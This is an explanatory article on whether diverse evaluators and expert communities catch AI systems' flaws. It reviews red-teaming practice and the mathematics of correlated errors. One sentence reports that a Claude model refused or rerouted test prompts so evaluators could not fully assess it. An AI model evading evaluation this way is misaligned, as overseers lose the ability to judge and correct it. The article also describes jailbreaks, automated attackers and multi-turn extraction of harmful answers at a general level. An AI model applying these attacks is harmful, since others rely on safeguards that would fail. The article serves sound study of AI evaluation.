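# Diversity among the evaluators of AI systems, and whether expert communities find their own errors

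## Who evaluates AI systems, and what a shared blind spot is

AI evaluation means testing an AI system for flaws, both before release and while people use it. A flaw here is any behaviour that an evaluation ought to catch, such as a chatbot giving working instructions for a poison or an AI office assistant forwarding private files to a stranger. An evaluator is a person, team or AI model that looks for flaws in a system or judges its outputs. Much of this work is called red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail. The term comes from Cold War military exercises in which "red" attackers played against "blue" defenders.

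Companies and governments rely on these tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so it matters what the tests miss. Adding evaluators helps if the new ones notice things that the others overlooked. But ten evaluators who trained in the same place and expect the same problems may miss much the same things as one. A similar worry applies to the wider communities of researchers who study AI risk, whose members may not correct each other's mistakes.

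### The evaluators in late 2026

Testing starts inside the laboratories, where staff write test prompts, run them on successive versions of a model, and increasingly use other models to generate attacks. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include difficult conversations from real use and attack prompts from an automated red-teaming agent called GPT-Red. Some of these tests use jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from a different attacker model that had written none of Astra's training data, so Astra could not pass just by learning the patterns in one attacker's prompts. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for jailbreaks, alongside human experts.

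Contracted red teamers are outsiders whom a laboratory hires temporarily to attack a model, often because they know a language or specialism that its staff don't. Independent testing organisations do similar work as a business or a mission. Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attacks, tested OpenAI's model Astra against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* also lists the research organisation Apollo Research among the outside testers. Paid raters have the narrower job of judging whether an output is harmful or wrong. In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 286 people rate 8,360 conversations in which others had tried to make a chatbot break its rules.

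Governments now test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry, studies what advanced models can do and how to reduce the risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and that the British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It therefore depends on companies' willingness to cooperate. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would submit its next models.

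Academics supply much of the material used to evaluate AI systems. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced 107 public red-teaming datasets and code repositories. Of these, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities working with companies, and 19 from companies alone. Users also evaluate AI systems, though few think of themselves as evaluators. They run into flaws while doing something else, and some flag bad replies.

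The last kind of evaluator is the AI judge, a model that grades model outputs. OpenAI used language models to decide whether GPT-5's replies were unsafe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could run tests directly. More than half of those 18 used an AI scorer, and none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring.

### Four steps at which a flaw can be lost

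Before a flaw in an AI system can be fixed, someone has to decide what to look for, find the flaw, judge it to be a flaw, and act on it. A house survey has the same steps and can fail in the same ways.

Even careful red teamers will miss harms left out of their written instructions and threat model, which is an account of who might cause what harm and how. CSET compares red teaming to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its testers lockpicks, and a bank that fears smooth talkers gives them personnel files, but either test reveals little about the other danger. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They conclude that the instructions limit which harms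 an exercise can surface.

Weidinger and colleagues provide a rough measure of what falls outside the checklist. They sorted conversations into twenty themes, using data from three red-teaming efforts and conversations that real users had flagged in 2023. Everyday advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations, or 30 per cent. The same theme made up only 20 of 3,767 conversations in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data, 16 of 3,883 in a public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, and 52 of 3,976 in the researchers' own project, which they had designed for even coverage. Part of this gap is an artefact, since the users were talking to a different system and may have flagged advice that was merely poor. But poor advice can also be a flaw, and hardly any of the red teamers had looked for it.

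Evaluators may know about a type of flaw and still miss it because their tests don't reach it. Of the 22 makers and users of red-teaming datasets whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked with single prompts. One of the other three explained that a model may refuse a blunt question about bomb-making and then give the answer piece by piece over a longer conversation. Sometimes the system being tested limits what evaluators can check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026 several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

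Small changes in wording matter here too. Feffer and colleagues gave one AI attacker 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. But all 45 versions came from five templates, so some other feature of those templates could explain either result.

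Evaluators then have to judge the model's outputs, and they can mistake a sign of a serious problem for a minor flaw. Many outputs are hard to judge. Two researchers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues could not say whether a model that prints an Ed Sheeran lyric has violated copyright. One of them also removed 100 copyright prompts from a widely used test set because he thought the labels were wrong. Another researcher pointed out that a model's bomb recipe may be fictional and harmless, which leaves it unclear whether the attack succeeded.

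Last, evaluators may report a serious flaw clearly, only for people already committed to the system to set the report aside. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people who do or manage red teaming in China. One, who worked for an outsourcing firm, recalled that leadership had angrily ordered his team to halt its attacks because "they want the blue team to win". A finding can also reach the developer without being published. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside evaluators need its approval to publish results from the red-teaming period before release, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Evaluators may publish freely about tests they run independently after release. OpenAI does describe acting on findings for GPT-5.6, by reproducing reported jailbreaks, fixing them and testing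 again.

### Blind spots, and three things that resemble them

A blind spot is a kind of flaw that an evaluator systematically misses. It can occur at any of the four steps: a tester who never tries a second prompt has a blind spot, and so does an organisation that never acts on one sort of complaint. A shared blind spot is one that most members of a group have, so adding similar members does little to remove it.

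In a single case, a random error looks the same as one caused by a shared blind spot. A tired rater might approve a vicious reply late in the afternoon that they would have caught in the morning. Random errors occur across all kinds of flaws, and a colleague with the same background will usually catch them. How much that colleague helps depends on how often the two misjudge the same cases.

Lack of skill is harder to separate from a blind spot. A beginner misses flaws of every kind and misses fewer with practice, whereas a blind spot can persist in an expert. A specialist in single-prompt attacks will keep getting better at them but may never find the flaws that a long conversation would reveal. The two can overlap, since a tester who knows no Basque lacks a skill and therefore regularly misses flaws in Basque. In practice, a different evaluator is needed when more training of the kind the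 current one has would not fix the problem.

Finally, a judgment can be difficult or disputed even when nobody has missed anything. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed was working abroad and struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law at home differed from the law where he worked. If two raters agree on what the model wrote and what would probably follow from it, but differ on whether people should have such an answer, they disagree about values. A third rater may break the tie but cannot discover who was right, so someone with authority over the policy has to choose.

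Supplying the missing facts is a workable way to tell a blind spot from a disagreement about the rule. If a rater passes a coded insult but changes his verdict after learning what the code means, he had a blind spot. If he understood the insult all along and thinks a villain in a story may say such things, he has a different view of what the rule should forbid. The raters in the study by Weidinger and colleagues had this second kind of disagreement, over whether a story promotes stereotypes by containing them. Real disputes often involve both, since people who have never been the target of an insult may know its dictionary meaning and still misjudge its effect.

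### Different people, different perspectives, different errors

Diversity among evaluators can mean three things. Demographic diversity means differences in traits such as age, gender, ethnicity and nationality. Perspective diversity means differences in what people know, assume, look for and count as a problem. Independence of errors describes evaluators' results, and means that two evaluators go wrong on the same cases no more often than chance would produce. A form can record demographics and an interview can reveal some of a person's perspective, but assessing independence requires giving both evaluators the same cases and comparing what they missed.

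A team can include women and men from many countries and still share the same academic training. The 22 researchers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues worked separately, but as a group they are similar. They live in eight countries on three continents, and all have a background in computer science. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, to be scored by measures such as the share of attacks that succeed. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science.

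Their origins still made some difference. A researcher in South Korea noticed that "that's a good question", a normal reply in English, sounds strange in Korean. One in China found that a question about phones and eyesight got a harsh warning in English and a casual dismissal in Chinese. Living in different places seems to have helped these people recognise flaws they encountered, but it did much less to change their idea of what red teaming is.

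Evaluators who look alike can still notice different errors if their occupations differ. A team of five 40-year-old men from one town would look uniform to critics of such teams, but it could include a pharmacist, a locksmith, a divorce lawyer, a primary-school teacher and a network engineer. The pharmacist would notice a wrong dose, and the lawyer would notice confident advice that would lead a parent to lose custody. The interviews by Ren and colleagues hint at the same effect. Fifteen of the 17 interviewees were men, and their average age was 26. Those at outsourcing firms described their task as playing the hacker, while an expert in risk and crisis management likened it to moderating content before anyone sees it. People with such different ideas of the task will probably test for different things.

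Demographics matter as well as trades. The five men may all miss a slur that a woman or a recent immigrant would catch, and studies of raters, discussed in a later section, find differences along such lines. Which team is better depends on which flaws the system has. Neither team's description establishes that its members' errors are independent, because a flaw that is very hard to see will escape both the pharmacist and the computer scientist.

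### What is known about who the evaluators are

Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2024 that very few red-teaming reports document the demographics of the people who judge the outputs. In the studies they cite from 2022, most red teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women. By contrast, their own pool of 313 people, from January 2024, was 56 per cent female and 30 per cent male, with about a tenth unrecorded. In that pool, 55 per cent gave their ethnicity as White and 24 per cent as Black or African American, and only 1 per cent were 65 or older. All of them lived in the United States and attacked the model only in English.

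Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. These figures don't show how similar the red teamers' training was or what each of them was looking for.

The evidence suggests that evaluators have a narrow range of training. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), drawing on earlier work, reports that most red teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, and that most testing covers only English. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 15 were doctoral students and one was at high school. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had less than a year of red teaming experience. Both groups are small and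 consist of people who agreed to talk, so they can't be used to estimate proportions for the field. They also underrepresent the companies that build the leading models. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, and three accepted.

There seems to be no public breakdown by training, previous occupation, nationality or gender of the staff who run internal evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same seems true of staff at the British institute, its counterparts abroad and the independent testing firms. AI judges are no better documented. CSET found no discussion of how reliable the judges' scores are in the manuals of the tools it surveyed.

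## How much a second evaluator adds when errors are shared

Laboratories publish too little about their evaluators for outsiders to tell how similar the evaluators' errors are. Outsiders can still calculate how much that similarity would matter. Engineers worked out most of the mathematics in the 1980s and 1990s, for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and it requires little beyond averages and probabilities.

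How much a second evaluator adds depends on whether the evaluators are detecting flaws or voting on a verdict. In detection, one finder is enough. If a red teamer gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter that nine colleagues tried and failed, as long as somebody can repeat the attack and confirm it. An extra searcher can waste time with false alarms but can't undo a colleague's find. For a verdict, several evaluators judge the same output and someone combines their votes, usually by majority. An extra voter can then overturn a correct verdict, as when two raters who miss a coded insult outvote one who recognises it.

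### Two searchers of the same kind

Suppose each evaluator misses a flaw with probability q, independently of the others. Then n evaluators all miss it with probability qⁿ. If each misses 30 per cent of flaws, three evaluators would together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent, and six would miss fewer than one in a thousand.

Some engineers once applied this kind of multiplication to flight-control software. They hoped that if separate teams each wrote a version of the same program and the aircraft followed the majority of the outputs, joint failures would be extremely rare. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that was too optimistic. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, described in a later section, then found that separately written programs failed together far more often than they would if their failures were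 independent. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the mathematics to searching a single program for faults, which is much closer to what evaluators of AI systems do.

The model starts from the fact that some flaws are harder to find than others. Write θ(x) for the chance that an evaluator of a certain kind misses flaw x. The average of θ over all the flaws, E[θ], is the share that one evaluator can expect to miss. Two evaluators of the same kind, working separately, both miss flaw x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging that over all the flaws gives

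E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from flaw to flaw. A variance is never negative, so two evaluators of the same kind miss at least as much as independence would predict, and they match the prediction only if every flaw is equally hard.

Two evaluators who never speak to each other can still have dependent errors. For any particular flaw, their misses are independent. But if we don't know which flaw is at stake, a miss by the first evaluator suggests that the flaw is probably a hard one, so we have more reason to expect the second to miss it too. Keeping the evaluators apart doesn't remove this dependence. Neither does a low miss rate, as Eckhardt and Lee pointed out, because the dependence comes from how much the chance of a miss varies between flaws.

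Suppose a chatbot has 100 flaws. Fifty are security flaws, such as obeying commands hidden in a web page, and fifty are language flaws, such as failing to recognize a threat phrased in slang. A programmer misses each security flaw with probability 0.1 and each language flaw with probability 0.9. On average, one programmer misses 5 security flaws and 45 language flaws, or 50 in all.

If the misses of two programmers were independent, the pair would miss a quarter of the flaws, or 25. But both miss a security flaw with probability 0.01 and a language flaw with probability 0.81, so together they miss 0.5 + 40.5 = 41. In the formula, 0.25 from independence plus a variance of 0.16 makes 0.41. The second programmer reduces the total by only 9. Ten programmers still miss about 17 flaws, almost all of them language flaws. If their misses were independent, they would be expected to miss only a tenth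 of one flaw.

Ten programmers still find some of the language flaws, because each has a one-in-ten chance of noticing any given one. If they had no chance, θ would equal 1 for those fifty flaws, and even a thousand programmers would miss them all. For most shared blind spots, the chance of noticing a flaw is probably between zero and one in ten.

The same reasoning applies to running one automated attacker repeatedly. Each run searches afresh with the same kind of evaluator, so returns diminish faster than they would if the runs were independent. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and may have found many, but the number of hours doesn't show which kinds the search would rarely reach.

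### Two searchers of different kinds

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs that teams develop in deliberately different ways. Each kind of evaluator now has its own difficulty function, θA for kind A and θB for kind B, and one evaluator of each kind will both miss a flaw with average probability

E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same flaws tend to be hard for both kinds, and negative if the flaws that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Unlike two evaluators of the same kind, a mixed pair can therefore do better than independence would predict.

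Suppose a linguist replaces the second programmer, and misses language flaws with probability 0.1 and security flaws with probability 0.9. The linguist alone also misses 50 flaws. But the programmer and the linguist both miss any flaw of either kind with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so together they miss 9. It takes 17 programmers to do as well as this pair.

Real evaluators seldom have such neatly opposed strengths. Littlewood and colleagues looked for the effect in an experiment in which 27 computer science students checked railway signalling code by reading it and 36 tested the running program. Each student looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. In the second program, 15 per cent of the checkers and 94 per cent of the testers missed one fault, while 81 per cent of the checkers and 28 per cent of the testers missed another. From the miss rates for all eight faults, they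 calculated that two checkers would miss 25.3 per cent of the faults, two testers 32.9 per cent, and one of each 17.9 per cent. If the checker's and tester's misses were independent, the mixed pair would miss 21.7 per cent.

In the first program, checkers and testers had slightly more trouble with the same faults than chance would produce. A mixed pair would still miss only 19.9 per cent of the faults, against 23.5 per cent for two checkers and 28.2 per cent for two testers. So a second evaluator who uses a different method can add more than one who uses the same method, even if the two evaluators share some difficulties. These figures are calculated for pairs that nobody actually formed, and sixteen planted faults are a small sample. But the miss rates used in the calculations came from people who did the checking and testing, and those rates varied a lot from fault to fault.

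Engineers now apply both models to software written by AI. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues used them on programs from 14 language models in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026). They found that pairing programs could improve reliability but did not eliminate correlated failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 joint failures among such programs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

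### Why agreement looks like completeness

A team whose members keep reporting the same flaws may well conclude that few other flaws remain. Biologists use a formal version of this reasoning to count animals. They catch some deer, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If nearly all do, the herd is probably small. With n₁ animals in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the population is n₁ × n₂ / m.

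Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to decide when to stop inspecting a document. Each inspector corresponds to a day's trapping, and each defect to a deer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains that the basic estimate assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. That assumption is badly wrong for the two programmers. Each finds 50 flaws, and they have 41 in common, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together they have found 59, so they would conclude that about 2 flaws remain, when there are actually 41.

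The programmer and the linguist would make the opposite mistake. Each finds 50 flaws, but only 9 are found by both, so they would estimate a total of about 278. They have found 91 of the 100 flaws, but would think 187 remained instead of 9.

| Pair of evaluators | Flaws in common | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each missing half | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
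| Two programmers | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| Programmer and linguist | 9 | 91 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

A manager who relied on these estimates would end the programmers' review and have the mixed pair continue, even though the programmers have missed far more.

The same bias occurs in public health, where researchers estimate the number of cases of a disease from the overlap between registers. One likely cause, according to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, is that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often also report it to the other registers. The registers then tend to include the same cases and miss the same cases, so the estimate comes out too low.

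Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents with a known number of defects. Six to eight software professionals at a NASA centre inspected each document. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version met the researchers' standard for useful accuracy, a typical error of no more than 20 per cent. They recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its estimates were typically 27 per cent too low.

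More evaluators and better formulas therefore help, but only up to a point, because different situations can produce the same counts. Two evaluators who independently found 82 per cent of 61 equally hard flaws would also report 50 each, with 41 in common. Their reports couldn't be told apart from those of the two programmers who missed 41 flaws. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) makes the general point that any such estimate requires an assumption that the data can't test.

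Planting known flaws, as in the railway experiment, partly solves this problem because the organisers can count the planted flaws that everyone missed. It works only for kinds of flaw that somebody has already thought of. Adding a very different kind of evaluator is also a useful check. If a linguist joins the two programmers and finds dozens of new flaws, the programmers' agreement was a poor sign that they had found everything.

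### Combining verdicts

The best-known argument for asking many judges is the 1785 jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) summarizes the theorem's premises, which are that each voter does better than chance and that the voters judge independently. If both hold, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the panel grows.

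A majority vote becomes more accurate quickly as independent judges are added. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 21 about 97 per cent. The theorem also shows that adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each is right less than half the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right only about 32 per cent of the time.

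Both halves of the theorem can apply to one panel at once. Suppose 80 of 100 chatbot replies are straightforward and 20 contain an insult in a code that most raters don't know. Each rater misjudges a straightforward reply with probability 0.1 and a coded one with probability 0.6, and so is right 80 per cent of the time on average. If the errors were independent, a majority vote of five raters would misjudge about 6 replies, but it misjudges about 14. Seven raters do slightly worse than five. A panel of several hundred judges the straightforward replies correctly but misjudges all 20 coded ones, which is as many errors as a single rater makes on average.

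Eckhardt and Lee found this pattern in majority votes among programs. If more than half of the programs that teams might write would fail on certain inputs, adding programs makes the majority more likely to fail on those inputs. In one of their hypothetical cases, the vote failed least often with seven programs. Even in a milder case, where no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail, a majority vote of five cut failures by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the programs had failed independently.

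A single number often serves to describe how much a panel loses through correlation. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of r, their effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 have an effective number of 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. The effective number of ten judges falls from 10 at a correlation of 0 to 1 at a correlation of 1. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1 / r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is about 3.3.

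The formula for the effective number comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Averaging several measurements reduces random variation, but less so when the measurements tend to err in the same direction. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would vary as little as the average of the correlated ones. It therefore measures duplication among the judges rather than their accuracy. Kohli found effective numbers between 2.0 and 2.5 for a panel of nine AI judges on tasks where the panel's accuracy ranged from 69 to 93 per cent.

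The average correlation also doesn't show which judges agree with each other. A panel of nine copies of one AI judge and one independent judge has an average correlation of 0.8, which gives an effective number of 1.2, even though the panel contains two independent opinions. Kohli checked for this problem with a second measure that doesn't need the correlations to be roughly equal, and got almost the same answer for Kohli's nine AI judges.

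The formula gives the wrong answer for detection. In the example above, the errors of two programmers have a correlation of 0.64, so the effective number of ten programmers is 1.5. But the ten leave 17 flaws, which is what about 2.5 independent evaluators would leave if each missed half. The formula also caps the effective number at 1.6, whereas fifty programmers would together leave less than one flaw. A panel that votes can reach a point where more members of the same kind add almost nothing, while a search can keep improving as long as each new searcher has some chance of finding the hard flaws.

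When judges share a source of error, adding more of them to a vote cannot reduce its error rate below a certain level. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) models AI judges whose errors come partly from a common source, such as the difficulty of the question, and partly from each judge's own quirks. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and the common source accounts for 30 per cent of the variation, the paper's result implies that even an unlimited panel will be wrong about 17 per cent of the time. A panel of five independent judges with the same accuracy would do slightly better, with an error rate of about 16 per cent.

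### When a weaker but different evaluator is the better choice

None of this makes differences between evaluators valuable in themselves. A manager who can afford only one more evaluator may have to choose between an excellent programmer much like the one already on the team and a mediocre outsider, and sometimes the outsider will add less.

For detection, the best second evaluator is the candidate who will miss the fewest of the flaws that the present evaluator misses. An outsider B is a better partner for A than a second evaluator of A's kind if E[θA × θB] is smaller than E[θA²]. B's overall miss rate matters only through its effect on E[θA × θB].

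In the example, a second programmer misses 82 per cent of the flaws that the first one misses (41 out of 50), so any outsider who would miss a smaller share of those flaws is a better second evaluator. An intern with no speciality, who misses each flaw with probability 0.7, finds 30 of the 100 flaws alone, against the programmer's 50. Yet the intern and the programmer together miss 35, while two programmers miss 41. An intern who missed each flaw with probability 0.9 would be a worse choice than a second programmer, because the pair would miss 45.

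The comparison changes if the other candidate is a better programmer than the first. With a programmer who misses 5 per cent of the security flaws and 80 per cent of the language flaws, the team would miss 36 flaws, almost as few as with the first intern. If that programmer missed only 70 per cent of the language flaws, the team would miss 32, and the objection would hold. The programmer's greater skill with security flaws barely affects these totals, because the team was already finding nearly all of those flaws.

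*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) discusses the same choice for programs. A very different method may be so unreliable that combining it with the best method is worse than using the best method twice. But two mediocre methods can beat the two best ones. Suppose there are 50 language flaws and 50 security flaws. One evaluator misses all the language flaws and a tenth of the security flaws, while another misses all the security flaws and a tenth of the language flaws. Each misses 55 flaws alone, more than the programmer does, but together they miss only 10.

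If two evaluators of kind A would do exactly as well as two of kind B, no calculation is needed to choose a pair. Littlewood and colleagues proved in 2000 that one of each is then better than either pair, unless the two kinds find exactly the same flaws hard to find. With more kinds and more places to fill, and similar conditions of equality, it is best to use every kind and spread the places evenly. Managers can sometimes create this equality by giving the weaker kind more time. For instance, the railway testers could have run more tests until they were as effective as the checkers.

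Without such equality, opposite strengths don't guarantee that a mixed pair will miss fewer faults. Littlewood and colleagues showed this with an imaginary railway program containing a different mix of faults. They calculated that two testers would leave 19.2 per cent of the faults and a mixed pair 19.4 per cent, even though the covariance was negative. The principle is right, but the example is weak because the calculation treats all the faults within each of two broad classes as equally hard, which makes two evaluators of the same kind look better than they are. With the recorded miss rates for the individual faults, two testers would leave about 23 per cent and the mixed pair about 19.

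The severity of the flaws matters as well as their number. An outsider who finds one way to extract instructions for a nerve agent may do more good than a programmer who finds thirty clumsy replies. Weighting each flaw by the harm it would cause leaves the formulas the same but may change the ranking of the candidates.

Choosing evaluators for verdicts is harder, because a weak judge can make the panel less accurate. Turkmen and colleagues proved that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate judges. If errors are correlated, the best panel may include a less accurate judge. Suppose two independent judges are each right 90 per cent of the time, and the panel needs a third. Adding a copy of one of them would leave the majority's accuracy at 90 per cent, because the copy and the original would always form a majority. Adding an independent judge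 who is right only 60 per cent of the time would raise it to about 92 per cent. But if two independent 60 per cent judges join one who is right 95 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 82 per cent of the time, much less often than the best judge alone.

Mixing judges of equal skill also doesn't always improve a majority vote. Littlewood and Miller found a simple rule for spreading different methods across a system that needs only one success, but no comparably simple rule for a majority of three. Littlewood and colleagues add that a mixed group of three can do worse than three identical members.

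Suppose a pharmacist, a divorce lawyer and a teenager judge 100 chatbot replies. Seventy are harmless, and everyone passes them. Ten contain a dangerous dose, ten give ruinous advice about custody, and ten are threats in current slang. Each judge recognises the ten harmful replies in their own field and passes the other twenty. So on all thirty harmful replies, two judges outvote the one who recognises the harm, and the majority is wrong. Three pharmacists would all catch the dangerous doses, so their majority would be wrong about only twenty.

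The mixed trio had all the necessary knowledge, but counting votes wasted it. If a single objection were enough to send a reply for closer inspection, the mixed trio would catch all thirty harmful replies and the three pharmacists would catch ten. But one oversensitive judge could then hold up many harmless replies, so someone would have to check whether each objection was sound.

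## Theorems about diverse groups and what they prove

The formulas for miss rates show that two different evaluators can find more flaws than two similar ones, provided they have trouble with different flaws. Supporters of diversity often claim there is a mathematical proof of something much stronger, that diverse groups do better than groups of experts. They usually have in mind two theorems that Lu Hong of Loyola University Chicago and Scott Page of the University of Michigan made famous. One is about averages of estimates, and the other is about teams that search for the best solution to a problem.

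### The diversity prediction theorem

Suppose several people estimate a number and someone averages their estimates. The theorem is that

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, and Page calls it the group's diversity.

Say three raters score the harmfulness of a chatbot's reply from 0 to 100, and the right score is 50. If they answer 40, 50 and 72, their average is 54, which has a squared error of 16. Their individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 484, or 194.7 on average, and the variance of their answers is 178.7. If they answer 60, 62 and 64, each is fairly close, but all three err in the same direction, so averaging hardly helps, and the squared error of their average is 144.

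The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Each rater's error is the difference between the rater's estimate and the group's mean, plus the difference between that mean and the right score. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the variance plus the group's squared error. The cross term disappears because differences from a mean always add up to zero. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any list of numbers, even random ones, regardless of who the raters are or how they reached their scores.

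It follows that the squared error of the group's average estimate is never larger than the members' average squared error. The group's estimate can still be worse than the best member's, as in the first trio, where one rater had the exact answer.

Despite the minus sign, adding diversity can raise the group's error, because the variance and the average error depend on the same estimates, so a change in one usually changes the other. Suppose the correct answer is 50 and a fourth rater joins the trio who answered 60, 62 and 64. Answers of 20 and 80 are equally inaccurate, and both increase the variance, but 20 lowers the group's error and 80 raises it.

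| Estimates | Average | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 72 | 54 | 194.7 | 178.7 | 16 |
| 60, 62, 64 | 62 | 146.7 | 2.7 | 144 |
| 60, 62, 64, 20 | 51.5 | 335 | 332.75 | 2.25 |
| 60, 62, 64, 80 | 66.5 | 335 | 62.75 | 272.25 |

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, accuses both Page and the political theorist Hélène Landemore of this mistake. Landemore wrote that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error by as much as one more unit of ability. That is true only if the other quantity stays fixed. Elsewhere, Page correctly writes that choosing the most diverse trio makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate one.

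The theorem implies that if two groups have the same average squared error, the more varied group has the more accurate average. But a manager who doesn't know the right score can't calculate the average squared error, and can see only that the newcomer disagrees with everyone else.

### The Hong-Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, consider a team looking for the best of many possible solutions, such as the most efficient design for an engine. Each member improves a design in their own way until they get stuck, and another member can then continue from there. The team stops when nobody can improve the design further.

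The theorem has five main premises:

- The problem is hard. Each solver, working alone, fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- The solvers are competent. None of them ever makes a solution worse.
- The solvers are diverse. For every solution except the best, someone in the pool can find an improvement.
- One kind of solver has a better average result than all the others.
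- The pool is large. The organiser can draw as many solvers as necessary, and the same kind of solver can come up repeatedly.

If these premises hold, then for some team size, a randomly drawn team does better than a team of the same size made up of the best individuals from a large enough pool.

A small example adapted from Romaniega shows how this can happen. Four designs are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ann can turn the 25 into the 50 and the 75 into the 100, but she cannot improve the 50. Ben can only turn the 50 into the 75, and Cara can only turn the 25 into the 50. If each design is equally likely to be the starting point, Ann averages 75 alone, and Ben and Cara average 68.75 each. Ten copies of Ann still average 75, because they all get stuck at the 50. Ann and Ben together always reach 100. Romaniega writes that no team without the best solver could beat her, but this is a slip, since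 Ben and Cara together average 81.25.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three numbers, such as 1, 4 and 11, and could check only the solutions that many places ahead, moving whenever it found a higher value. With numbers from 1 to 12, there were 1,320 possible solvers. Over 50 trials, a team of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, while a team of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. With numbers up to 20, the random team led by more, 96.1 to 93.5. With numbers up to 12 and teams of twenty, it led by less, 94.7 to 93.8, because the twenty best solvers were less alike than the ten best.

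These solvers differed very little in ability. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. Choosing members at random therefore lowered the average member's score by only about 1.5 points. The gap between a skilled red teamer and a beginner is probably far larger.

### What the proof compares

Page, in *Making the Difference* (2007), called the theorem a logical truth like the Pythagorean theorem. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that it was false as stated and trivial once corrected. She noticed that the formal version of the diversity premise requires only that someone moves away from each solution that isn't the best, so solvers can move back and forth between two equally good solutions without ever improving. Thompson gave an example with four solutions in which no team beats the best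 individual. The theorem becomes correct if no two solutions have the same value.

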